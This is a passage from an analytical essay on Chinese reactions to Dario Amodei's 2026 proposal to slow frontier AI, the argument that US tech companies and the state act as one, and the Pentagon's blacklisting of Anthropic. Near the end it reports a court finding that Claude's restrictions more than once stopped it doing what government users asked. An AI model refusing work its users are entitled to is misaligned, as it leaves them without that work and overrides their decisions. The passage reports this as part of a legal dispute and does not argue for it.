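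Amodei had partly answered this charge two months earlier in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), a response to reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. If Anthropic mainly wanted to escape cheap competition, the ban would have helped it immediately in its home market. Still, a Chinese lab with fewer chips and no access to Claude's outputs would probably produce weaker models, so the measures he did support would also help Anthropic, but more slowly.

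Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, made the most general argument, that technology companies have a short-term incentive to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. In Liu's view, once people believe that AI will decide national security or the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Governments then give it more attention, competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and investors value it more highly.

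Liu's argument explains why a company might warn about its own product even though doing so seems bad for sales, but it does not show that the warning is false. Liu himself said that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously. Becoming strategic infrastructure also has drawbacks for a company, because governments regulate such companies closely and sometimes give them orders. Nor is it clear that investors welcomed the essay. Long Yue's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* ("Anthropic's CEO on slowing AI research"), mentioned talk that a slowdown would hit AI shares hard.

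Liu thought that talk of a Chinese threat served to help the United States in its rivalry with China and to raise the value of some frontier labs. Both this view and the English report as a whole combine the posturing reading with the charge of containment. But the report emphasizes the company, while the Chinese commentary mentions Washington's hegemony and does not discuss Anthropic's business.

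The intended audience may explain the difference. The English report quotes Chinese experts and American sceptics, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Foreign readers were already hearing that charge at home and would accept it more easily than a charge of American hegemony. Trump was also due to meet Xi Jinping on 24 September, which gave a state-owned newspaper some reason to blame a company when addressing Americans.

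The coverage of Stargate casts some doubt on this explanation because it showed the opposite pattern. The English edition stressed Washington's intent, while the Chinese edition stressed the companies' doubtful finances. The two texts of September 2026 also belong to different genres. A short commentary usually makes one accusation, but a reporter who interviews three experts will probably get several.

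Later summaries removed some of the qualifications in Global Times' English report. The report quoted The Atlantic as observing that some people would dismiss the essay as "po-faced posturing". ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) makes it seem that The Atlantic itself accused Amodei of fear-mongering to dominate the market.

### What the ministries said

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay on Monday 14 September. According to Castillo and Chan, he called on all parties to work together on AI and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve no one's interest.

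This was more than the ministry had offered in February, when its spokeswoman said she was not familiar with Anthropic's accusation of distillation. Guo was clearly criticising the essay, but in the passage that Castillo and Chan quote he names neither Amodei nor the US government. He could have said the same about a company seeking profit or about Washington seeking control, so it is unclear which he had in mind. At the same briefing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he also promoted a positive message, reporting that Xi had just proposed an initiative on open-source AI at the BRICS summit in New Delhi.

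Guancha's article *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* ("Brake or no brake on AI, China always gets dragged in") appears to contain another reply to the essay. It quotes the spokeswoman Mao Ning as opposing attacks on China and the distortion of facts, but she spoke on 11 September, the day before the essay came out.

A more serious confusion concerns the Ministry of Commerce. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, a report for the technology site The Next Web, Stan (2026) wrote that the ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. Stan concluded that the ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. If true, this would be important because a ministry has more authority than any newspaper.

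Stan cited Global Times for the remark. But in ChinaTechNews' summary of the Global Times report, the ministry is responding to American allegations that Chinese companies had distilled US models on an industrial scale. Castillo and Chan likewise link the ministry's remarks, including its accusation that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", to the security agencies' advisory. The ministry was therefore answering the US government, and Stan seems to have mistaken its answer for a response to the essay because Global Times covered both in one article. There is no good evidence that the commerce ministry commented on Amodei.

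Beijing objected to Amodei tying caution to an American lead, not to caution itself. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Sun Chenghao, a scholar of US–China relations at Tsinghua University, thought safety and advantage had become hard to separate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's computing power.

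### Commentators who accepted the danger

Hu Xijin, the former editor of Global Times, believed that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risks of AI. Hu (2026) nevertheless called Amodei the most extreme Cold War thinker in American AI in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn a frontier slowdown into a cage for China's AI"). The piece, which Hu posted on the Chinese news site Phoenix, represents only his own opinion.

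According to Hu, American AI companies had two problems. Their agents were becoming dangerous at least as fast as they were becoming useful. Hu mentioned acquaintances who installed an AI agent on a separate computer because they feared it would steal their bank passwords. Meanwhile, Chinese models cost much less and were either three to six months behind the best American ones or level with them. A slowdown that also restricted China would address both problems, so Hu described the essay as one arrow aimed at two birds.

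Hu argued, as the Chinese Global Times commentary had not, that Amodei lacked the means to hold China back himself and so had to mobilise the US government. This applies the lobbying reading to a plan for containment. It explains why a company would repeat Washington's language even if Washington had not written the essay. It also allows for differences between companies. Hu noted that Altman had not publicly accused China's open-source models, whereas Amodei had made himself their opponent. Hu's claim about Amodei went too far, given what Amodei had written about open-weight models in July.

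Hu also argued that because AI was still tied to geopolitics, Chinese readers who welcomed the essay's call for safety should ask how the US government could exploit it. An official who took this advice would watch for new restrictions even after concluding that Amodei was sincere.

She Zongming, a columnist for the technology site DoNews, doubted Amodei's standing more than his motives. *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* ("AI is the Nine Yin Manual, but Dario Amodei is no Wang Chongyang") compares advanced AI to a dangerous martial-arts manual in a well-known Jin Yong novel. The master Wang Chongyang wins the manual in a contest, locks it away and forbids his disciples to study it. The other fighters accept this because they respect him, he makes no money from the manual, and they trust him as a judge. She Zongming thought that fears about AI were well founded but that Amodei could not fill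 Wang's role because he sells the technology.

This is a fair objection to the second step of Amodei's plan, in which competing companies would set limits for one another. It is weaker against the first step, which would use outside evaluators so that nobody has to trust the company.

Long's article on Wallstreetcn relayed Amodei's interview with the American broadcaster CBS, including his account of people trying to use AI for biological weapons, without attributing a hidden purpose to him. Chinese readers could thus find coverage that presented his warning as sincere.

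### Whether Washington wanted a slowdown

Trump said on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The Straits Times quotes him as blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. His remarks are strong evidence against the view that Amodei's central proposal expressed the US government's intent. An official in Beijing who took the essay as advance notice of policy would have expected American labs to slow down with federal backing, but Trump rejected the idea within a day.

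Guancha observed that American politicians disagreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei about slowing AI development but brought up China whenever they discussed competition. Trump and Amodei both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they differed over whether American companies could risk using any of their lead to slow down.

Even on the restrictions, the administration agreed with Amodei only in part. It shared his view of distillation, and its security agencies had issued their advisory before he published. But it had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies in May, while Amodei wanted powerful chips kept out of China. The essay therefore matched the government's intent well on distillation and poorly on chips, and did not match it on the slowdown. Chinese commentators who treated the essay as a single plan from Washington missed these differences.

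Part of Amodei's plan later gained official support. Trump and Xi's summit produced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident hotline and wrote that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Anyone who had dismissed the whole essay after Trump's remarks would not have expected this support. The administration may have been persuaded or may have had its own reasons, but either way, the September essay did not report a decision already made.

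### What a slowdown would cost Anthropic

A company that wanted only to impress investors would not normally offer to delay its products, so such an offer is evidence against a purely commercial reading. The strength of that evidence depends on who else slows down.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, was beating OpenAI commercially and was preparing to go public. A leader can gain from a rule that slows everyone, because its competitors lose the chance to catch up. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but still objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

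Amodei presented a similar point as an advantage of his plan, writing in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, Anthropic would lose little from a coordinated slowdown, so proposing one is weak evidence of the company's sincerity.

Guancha reported that David Sacks, who had overseen AI policy for Trump, said OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous. He also thought that trading some performance for greater reliability was good business. If so, even a voluntary slowdown would be weak evidence that the companies were sacrificing anything.

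Anthropic's only unilateral commitment in September was to admit outside evaluators. That carries some risk, since evaluators with an employee's access would report incidents that the company might prefer to keep quiet, but it takes no product off the market. Altman went a little further in words. According to DoNews, he offered to postpone OpenAI's share offering if safety was not assured, though OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether it was.

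By the end of November, the companies had made greater sacrifices. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, and Altman said that slowing down had done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Anthropic had already completed its share offering on 19 November. If Amodei had raised the alarm only to sell those shares, he had less reason to keep raising it afterwards, and even less to postpone a model.

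Amodei still had reasons that were not purely about safety. He hoped to turn Anthropic's voluntary steps into legislation, and a company that already follows a rule has an advantage when its competitors must adopt it. Anthropic also recruits people who care about safety, and Amodei wrote that a responsible reputation attracted candidates and pushed other companies to improve. The delay is evidence that he was willing to lose some ground for his proposals, but not that he expected to lose in the long run.

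### The November proposals and the Hong Kong forum

Amodei's essay of 30 November set out five principles for American legislation:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to submit to testing and audits;
- outside evaluators would work inside the labs;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the industry would pace the development of the most capable models.

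Amodei kept his conditions on China. He repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and said his September plan sought coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

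Chinese experts responded within days, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the discussion from a South China Morning Post report.

Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, so he is closer to policymakers than the commentators Global Times interviewed. "Development is paramount," he said. He argued that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy and should not curb progress because of any single worry. He said any restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

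Gao rejected a general slowdown, but in his reported remarks he did not attribute a motive to the people who proposed it. A Chinese official could agree with those remarks whether he thought Amodei was sincere, greedy or working for Washington. Gao's exception also brings him closer to Amodei than the headline suggests, because a system that builds its own successors might well exceed its design limits, and Amodei wanted to limit the speed of that process. They still disagree about other AI progress, which Gao would let continue, while Amodei wanted to pace the most capable models in general.

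Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, came closer to the posturing reading. He said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. This remark mildly questions the motives of the people making the proposal, but it does not allege a plan by the US government. Gong's main argument did not depend on those motives. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

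The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This supports some of Amodei's case. If Xue is right, a rule that restricts only dangerous systems, as Gao preferred, could take effect too late.

None of the reported speakers accused the American companies of containment, although Amodei still supported the restrictions that had angered Global Times in September. The speakers may have been polite because the forum was about international cooperation, or the short news summary may have left out their harsher remarks. Researchers who work on AI may also have been more interested in recursive self-improvement than in Amodei's opinion of China.

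If Chinese officials oppose a slowdown because they put development first, as Gao does, a serious accident or better evidence of danger might change their minds. But if they believe a slowdown is meant to contain China, neither would be enough, and Washington would probably have to relax its restrictions before they took the idea seriously.

Incident reporting is easier to agree on because neither country has to slow its AI development. Amodei had applauded the new hotline, and Gong wanted the two governments to put it into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. By early December it was unclear how much progress they had made. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it when Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen in November.

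## The argument that American technology companies and the state act as one

Some Chinese scholars think it hardly matters whether an American executive speaks for a company or for Washington, because the two have become so closely tied. Zhao (2025), in *Silicon soldiers of fortune*, an article for China Daily, described a "tech-security complex" and wrote that the "fusion of government and corporate power" in it was accelerating. Zhao, a professor at Fudan University, compared it with the military-industrial complex of the Cold War, when contractors such as Lockheed Martin profited from the Soviet threat. On this view, a chief executive would need no instructions from Washington to write an essay that resembled, as Global Times put it, a Cold War script.

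Most of this scholarship concerns the tech right. *The Tech Right and the Transformation of U.S. Technology Security Strategy* (Cai and Li, 2025) defines it loosely as a coalition of nontraditional Silicon Valley elites, venture capitalists and technocratic entrepreneurs. In most accounts, its central figure is Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir. In a January 2025 feature for Global Times, Li Meng and Dai Runzhi cited Stanford professor Neil Malhotra's observation that most members of the group came from venture capital, not from the seven largest technology companies.

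Proof that Thiel's associates had merged with the Trump administration would not show that Altman or Amodei had. Their frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, made most of the announcements that Chinese commentators argued over. Thiel was one of OpenAI's first donors in 2015, but an early donation does not make the company part of his later alliance with Trump.

### How the alliance is supposed to work

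Scholars who make this argument usually start with campaign money. Li Ruixiang wrote in Wenhua Zongheng in June 2026 that Silicon Valley donated more than $394 million in the 2024 election, and that major technology companies spent more than $100 million on lobbying in 2024 and 2025. Sun Xi argues in the magazine's October issue that Trump gave the tech right and the Silicon Valley establishment deregulation in return. As an example, Li Ruixiang says the new administration dropped a third of the government's enforcement actions against technology companies.

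The timing is consistent with dropping the cases to repay donors, though a Republican administration would probably have dropped some of them anyway. Li Ruixiang also mentions that Musk and Bill Gates gave large sums to opposing camps, so the $394 million cannot all have come from one bloc.

The argument also rests on the movement of people between technology companies and government. Sun names Vice President Vance, Musk and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as tech-right figures who entered government after the election. Cai and Wang add that Kratsios came from the company Scale AI, and that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, came from Palantir. Before taking office, Helberg founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings legislators together with technology executives. Zhao quotes him calling it "a coalition to win the second Cold War with China". People also move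 from government to companies. By Li Ruixiang's count, more than 60 per cent of Palantir's core executives once worked in military intelligence or federal security agencies.

Zhao extends the argument to Congress, where "tech hawks" write laws against China. His two examples of legislators with technology backgrounds, Mark Warner and Jacky Rosen, are both Democrats. The complex he describes could therefore survive a change of president, while an alliance built on Trump's debts to his donors might not.

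Federal contracts give the companies a reason to stay close to the government. Li Ruixiang reports that Palantir won more than $2 billion in national security contracts in 2023 and 2024. Cai and Wang cite a March 2026 army contract with the weapons company Anduril, worth $20 billion over ten years. On 1 May, the Defense Department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to put their technology on its most highly classified networks. Before Trump's inauguration, Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, told Global Times that more such contracts would strengthen the American military and might make Washington more willing to use it.

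Palantir won its $2 billion while Biden was president, so the money was not a reward for supporting Trump. It shows that a company can depend heavily on the security agencies under either party.

The scholars also describe a shared ideology. Sun writes that the tech right believes in "technological accelerationism", the idea that faster technical progress will end economic stagnation and that excessive regulation hinders this progress. Li Ruixiang describes a related belief among Silicon Valley elites that companies that run on data and algorithms govern better than slow democratic bureaucracies. Companies could then present deregulation as necessary for the country to compete with China. Pan Menglu of Northeast Normal University examines the alliance through Thiel's thought. Cowhig (2026), in a bibliography compiled with ChatGPT, describes Pan's article as linking Thiel to the political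 theorists Carl Schmitt and Leo Strauss.

Sun finds the ideology in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a White House report of July 2026 that Kratsios drafted. According to Sun, Thiel and others blame a hands-off approach to science for technological stagnation and admire the Cold War, when the state directed research towards large goals. They therefore want the state to play a larger role in research and a smaller one in the market. These aims are compatible, since a company can reasonably want both public research money and few rules about what it sells.

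But Sun thinks technology investors were only one influence on the report. It also promises apprenticeships and new roles for community colleges, which Sun sees as a concession to Trump's less educated voters, and it restricts foreigners' access to American research. Sun expects these aims to conflict and warns that the alliance between the older right and the tech right could break. Li Meng and Dai had already identified one disagreement within the alliance before the inauguration. Technology companies wanted more skilled immigrants, while Trump's "Make America Great Again" base wanted fewer immigrants of every kind.

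### Who wrote the AI Action Plan

If companies draft the government's policies, it matters much less whether a statement comes from a company or an official. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 seemed to offer an example. The headline of Li Ziyu's report in Huanqiu said the plan was a disguised gift to big technology companies and would not serve the public. The report quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, who said that technology billionaires had written the plan for their own benefit.

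Huanqiu relayed this as American criticism, quoted no Chinese analyst and gave no evidence of who had drafted which passage. West was arguing with other Americans about regulation, where it helps to show that the other side's policy was bought. The quotation was useful to a Chinese newspaper because a charge of corruption is more persuasive when an American makes it.

Cai and Wang offer a more exact account of how companies took part. The White House science office asked for public comments in February 2025, and in April the government published 10,068 of them, including submissions from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Cai and Wang conclude that these gave the administration material for the plan. The record supports this modest claim. Several of OpenAI's requests reappeared in the plan, but anyone could send a comment, and the companies did not all ask for the same things, so officials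 had to choose among their requests.

Li Ruixiang gives a better example of companies shaping the rules. Amazon, Google and others lobbied through trade associations for a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws in court and pressure states by withholding federal money. Li Ruixiang rightly calls this a major victory for Silicon Valley. However, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ten-year ban from a budget bill. The companies had persuaded the president but not the legislature, so this example shows them acting as one with the executive branch at most, not with the whole state.

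### Capital and the state

Some of these arguments draw on a Marxist idea about monopoly. Lenin wrote in 1917 that monopoly capitalism was turning into "state-monopoly capitalism", as the largest business groups and the state merged. Communist theorists used the concept for decades to explain Western governments. With it, an analyst can infer what a government will do from the interests of the largest companies, without having to trace contacts between executives and officials.

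Li Ruixiang makes a similar argument without setting out the theory. Li argues that a few companies control the data, algorithms and computing power that AI requires. Because society depends on this infrastructure, the companies can bargain with their regulators for rules that suit them. The government, in turn, needs the companies to maintain American dominance of digital technology. The result is "government-business symbiosis" (政商共生), in which Washington protects the companies abroad and they supply the technology for its power. Cai and Li similarly describe "techno-financial capital" whose interests converge with those of national security.

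However, symbiosis can mean either that the companies control the state or that they are its tools. Li Ruixiang mainly argues that companies are taking over public power, but also calls them the core tool of American digital hegemony and says that Amazon and Microsoft cut some countries off from cloud services in support of US sanctions. The companies should win a serious dispute with the state if they control it and lose if they are its tools, so an official in Beijing cannot use a theory that allows for both to predict the outcome.

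A broader Marxist essay, written by Chen Wenling and Zhou Haoming in June 2026, discusses particular companies even less. They trace the crisis of capitalism to the contradiction between socialised production and private ownership. They treat the AI boom as a financial bubble, and American efforts to cut China out of supply chains as a way of passing the crisis on to others. On that account, the United States would pursue this policy regardless of what Altman or Amodei requested.

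*China's AI Strategy*, a translation of a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng, distinguishes between rival factions of American capital. Di is a deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from the planning agency and the foreign ministry. He writes that the tech right around Thiel "overpowered Wall Street and the Federal Reserve" and became the Trump administration's main source of money and senior officials. In his account, West Coast investors then used the president's support against East Coast financial capital. He takes the 2025 law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of the dollar, as a sign of this.

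In Di's account, one group of capitalists has gained the upper hand over another and could presumably lose it again. Di also believed that the American AI boom was a bubble that would burst between 2026 and 2030. He thought Nvidia was making money by selling "shovels" in a gold rush, while most well-known AI companies had little prospect of profit. That judgement now looks wrong about Anthropic, which had reported two profitable quarters by September 2026. But if Di is right about the bubble, a crash would reduce the fortunes that bought the tech right its influence.

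### How Kimi K3 divided the Americans

The fullest Chinese argument that the United States does not act as a single bloc came from Zheng Ge, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in an August 2026 interview published as Wenhua Zongheng's *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026) ("After $470 billion evaporated, the US finally revealed its real calculation in blocking Chinese AI"). Zheng discussed the American reaction to Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot had released on 16 July. The model led a ranking for website coding, ahead of every closed model, and cost less than a tenth as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Zheng identified three groups of Americans, in finance, politics and industry, and said each was internally divided.

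American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days, and an index of semiconductor shares fell nearly 10 per cent in a week. Zheng attributes the fall to the threat that a nearly equal model that anyone can download poses to the business of selling closed models at high prices. Other investors expected cheap models to enlarge the market and increase demand for computing. The fall may also have had causes besides Kimi, since Goldman Sachs called it a "deleveraging event", meaning investors were reducing positions they had financed with borrowed money.

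The politicians disagreed about whether restrictions on China worked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his allies were more cautious than Kratsios and Treasury Secretary Bessent, both of whom had attacked Moonshot. According to Zheng, Lutnick had told Congress that China could not make advanced AI chips, then had to admit that the American chips he had approved for sale there were not selling well.

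Companies divided according to what they sold. Zheng says that 25 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Meta and Palantir, signed a letter on 24 July in support of open-weight models. The nearly 200 start-ups whose appeal China's commerce ministry cited had written to the White House two days earlier. The magazine's editors say more than 70 companies opposed a ban, a figure that may include firms that signed later.

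Zheng attributes the signatures to the companies' places in the supply chain. AI models run on chips and cloud services, so the sellers of those products gain when models become cheap and more people use them. Palantir needs models that it can install in its own systems, which suit it better than rented models that their owners can alter or switch off. The start-ups had built their products on Chinese models, and one founder said that a ban would force them all to buy from Anthropic. Zheng concludes that the quarrel was really about how to divide the AI industry's profits.

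This explains a good deal, but it does not entirely fit the stock market's reaction. If cheap models are good for chip makers, semiconductor shares should have risen. Investors apparently feared that labs with lower profits would build fewer data centres. Nvidia's enthusiasm for open models may therefore have rested partly on a hope about how its market would develop.

Anthropic was the most conspicuous absentee from the letter. Zheng puts closed labs in the opposing camp, along with officials such as Kratsios and Bessent and people who move between government and the labs. He names Dean Ball, who went from advising the White House on AI to a strategy post at OpenAI. According to Zheng, Ball suggested that the government should create "a great deal of regulatory risk" around Chinese models so that American companies would avoid them. Fusion theorists also point to this revolving door, but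 in Zheng's account it connects only some officials to some companies.

Anthropic's absence is weak evidence that it wanted a ban, and Amodei had denied in July that it did. Zheng knew of the denial but accused Amodei of "selective deceleration", meaning that he wanted to slow everyone except himself. The accusation is unfair when applied to one of the measures Zheng lists, compulsory safety tests for all models, because those would cover Claude too. His objection about cost is stronger, since a large lab can easily pay for such tests but a university or a small open-source project may not be able to. Zheng compares the tests to a nineteenth-century British law that required someone to walk in front of each motor vehicle with a red flag. He thinks that law protected the carriage trade more than the public.

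Zheng also borrows Marx's distinction between a machine and the capitalist use of that machine, arguing that the important question is who owns a technology and on what terms. When American critics called Chinese open models "communist AI", Zheng replied that open-source licences were an American invention, and that critics who found the free circulation of knowledge communist must think capitalism meant monopoly rent. Zheng places other capitalists, including Nvidia and Microsoft, on the opposite side from the monopolists.

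Guancha's article on the dispute, published on 23 July, also reported divisions. Some officials wanted to put Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American dealings with listed companies. The investor Bill Gurley accused lobbyists of presenting ordinary competition as a security threat, and former Trump advisers warned that restrictions would mostly benefit a few companies with closed models. Guancha accepted that AI safety was a real problem but said companies were also using it to protect their profits.

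The article traced the case for restriction to the "rationalist" community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and accused its members of worrying about Chinese open models while keeping quiet about closed American ones. The accusation is wrong about Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments. The article's account is also hard to reconcile with Sun's. If one influential group in Silicon Valley wants AI controlled like nuclear weapons and another opposes regulation, the industry has no single ideology to share with the government. Zheng tries to reconcile the two accounts by arguing that these schools of thought all regard technology as an independent force and democratic politics as an obstacle. Even if they do, they asked Washington for opposite policies.

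By the summer of 2026 the companies were also spending money against each other. Wenhua Zongheng reported, in its introduction to an article on AI and the American parties, that OpenAI and Anthropic had put more than $23 million into an "AI civil war" over one congressional seat in Manhattan. The Chinese investment news site 投中网 published reading notes on another essay in the magazine, Kang Jie's "Trump against Trump". The notes, *我研究了1小时特朗普主义* (2026), open by remarking that Trump and Silicon Valley do not have many interests in common.

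### A version that could turn out to be wrong

A determined supporter of the fusion reading can fit all of this into it by treating any quarrel between the companies and the government as a dispute within one bloc. Wenhua Zongheng's editors came close to this in November 2026, when Nvidia began investigating national security concerns about its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In their introduction to Sun's article, they described the affair as Washington disciplining the AI industry again, although Nvidia's board had ordered the investigation. Two weeks later Nvidia reinstated Huang and, as NPR reported, Trump claimed credit. One could call the investigation discipline and the reinstatement reconciliation, but neither label would help show whether the companies and the state act as one.

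To be testable, the theory has to name the members of the bloc before anyone knows how a dispute will end. The scholars' own mechanisms supply the criteria:

- the company's founders or main investors helped to finance Trump's campaign or his allies;
- its former staff hold senior posts in his administration;
- it depends heavily on federal contracts.

If the theory is right, companies in the bloc should side with the administration on a particular policy towards China, and companies outside it should have less influence on the result. Public opposition from a member would be evidence against the theory, especially if the company had something to lose by speaking up. So would a decision that favoured an outsider over a member's objections.

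Palantir meets all three conditions better than almost any other company. Yet it signed the letter in favour of open models two days after Kratsios and Bessent had attacked Moonshot. Anthropic was the company closest to those officials on distillation, although it had been in open conflict with the Pentagon since the spring. A forecast based on money, appointments and contracts would have placed Palantir closer to the officials than Anthropic. Palantir's signature is only moderately strong evidence, because the letter supported open-weight models in general and a company takes little risk when it signs alongside 24 others.

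The decisions that followed did not clearly favour either camp. The August voluntary framework spared Chinese open-weight models from safety tests, as many American companies would have wanted, while the September distillation advisory repeated much of Anthropic's complaint. One would expect such mixed results if rival companies were lobbying a divided administration.

The theory fits domestic regulation considerably better. The Trump administration removed Biden's safeguards, eased permits for data centres and moved against state AI laws, most of which Trump's backers in the industry had wanted. A Chinese official could fairly treat the companies and the White House as close partners on US deregulation, while expecting them to disagree about chips and Chinese models.

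Even there the partnership had limits. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find software weaknesses and combine them into a complete attack. Cai and Wang cite a New York Times report from early May that the administration was considering government reviews of new models. They attribute the change to a "logic of power": Trump helps companies when their technology strengthens him and restrains them when it threatens him. This explanation is more predictive than fusion because it allows for conflict and identifies who will start it. But Cai and Wang apply it to events that had already happened, and almost any decision can be described afterwards as a response to a threat. To test it, they would have to specify in advance which products or refusals Trump will find threatening.

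## What Chinese writers concluded when Washington overruled a company

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the US government blacklisted it. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut foreigners off from its two most capable models, and Anthropic obeyed within a day.

Disputes like these are evidence against the fusion reading. They also test the instrument reading, under which the government should get its way. Many Chinese commentators thought it had. They were mostly right about the June dispute, but in the earlier one the government punished Anthropic without getting what it had asked for.

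### The refusal and the blacklisting

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Claude was the first commercial model of its kind on the military's classified networks. Press reports later linked Claude to the American raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, an early account from Fudan University, Yao and Li (2026) write that Anthropic angered officials by asking the Pentagon whether the reports were true and restating its limits on Claude's use.

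In *AI Crossroads*, written for the state-run English-language magazine Beijing Review, Wang Jiahao (2026) set out both sides' reasons. In talks on renewing the contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance inside the United States, and weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei argued that current AI lacks a soldier's judgement and could harm civilians or allied troops. The Pentagon answered that law and military policy already prohibited such uses, and that a private company should not have a veto over national security. If the Pentagon was right about the law, the exceptions would have barely restricted it in practice, so the dispute was largely about who would decide how the military could use Claude.

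Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5.01 p.m. on 27 February to back down. According to Yao and Li, the Pentagon was considering two measures if he did not. One was to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would cut the company off from federal business. The other, which alone would have made Anthropic fully an instrument of the government, was to use the Defense Production Act to requisition Claude and modify it for military use.

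Amodei did not give in, and the government chose the label. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the classified networks. The government formally applied the label to Anthropic on 4 March. Washington had usually reserved the label for foreign adversaries, but it had not placed similar restrictions on Chinese competitors, as Axios reported in *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026).

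Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. In August the same court found that designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the military considered necessary, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted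 because of the contract term and not Anthropic's support for AI regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

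So far, the government has won the right to exclude Anthropic from defence work. It has not obtained a version of Claude without limits, and there is no sign that it carried out its threat to requisition the model. An official who held the instrument reading would have correctly predicted that Anthropic would suffer for refusing, but wrongly expected it to give in.

### The charge that Anthropic brought it on itself

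Chinese commentators showed little sympathy for Anthropic. The company had accused three Chinese labs of copying Claude only days before Washington blacklisted it, and many commentators enjoyed seeing Washington use the language of national security against it. The Atlantic Council found this glee in the official, semi-official and social media it surveyed during the first weeks of the dispute. One outlet described "chaos at the heart of US tech governance".

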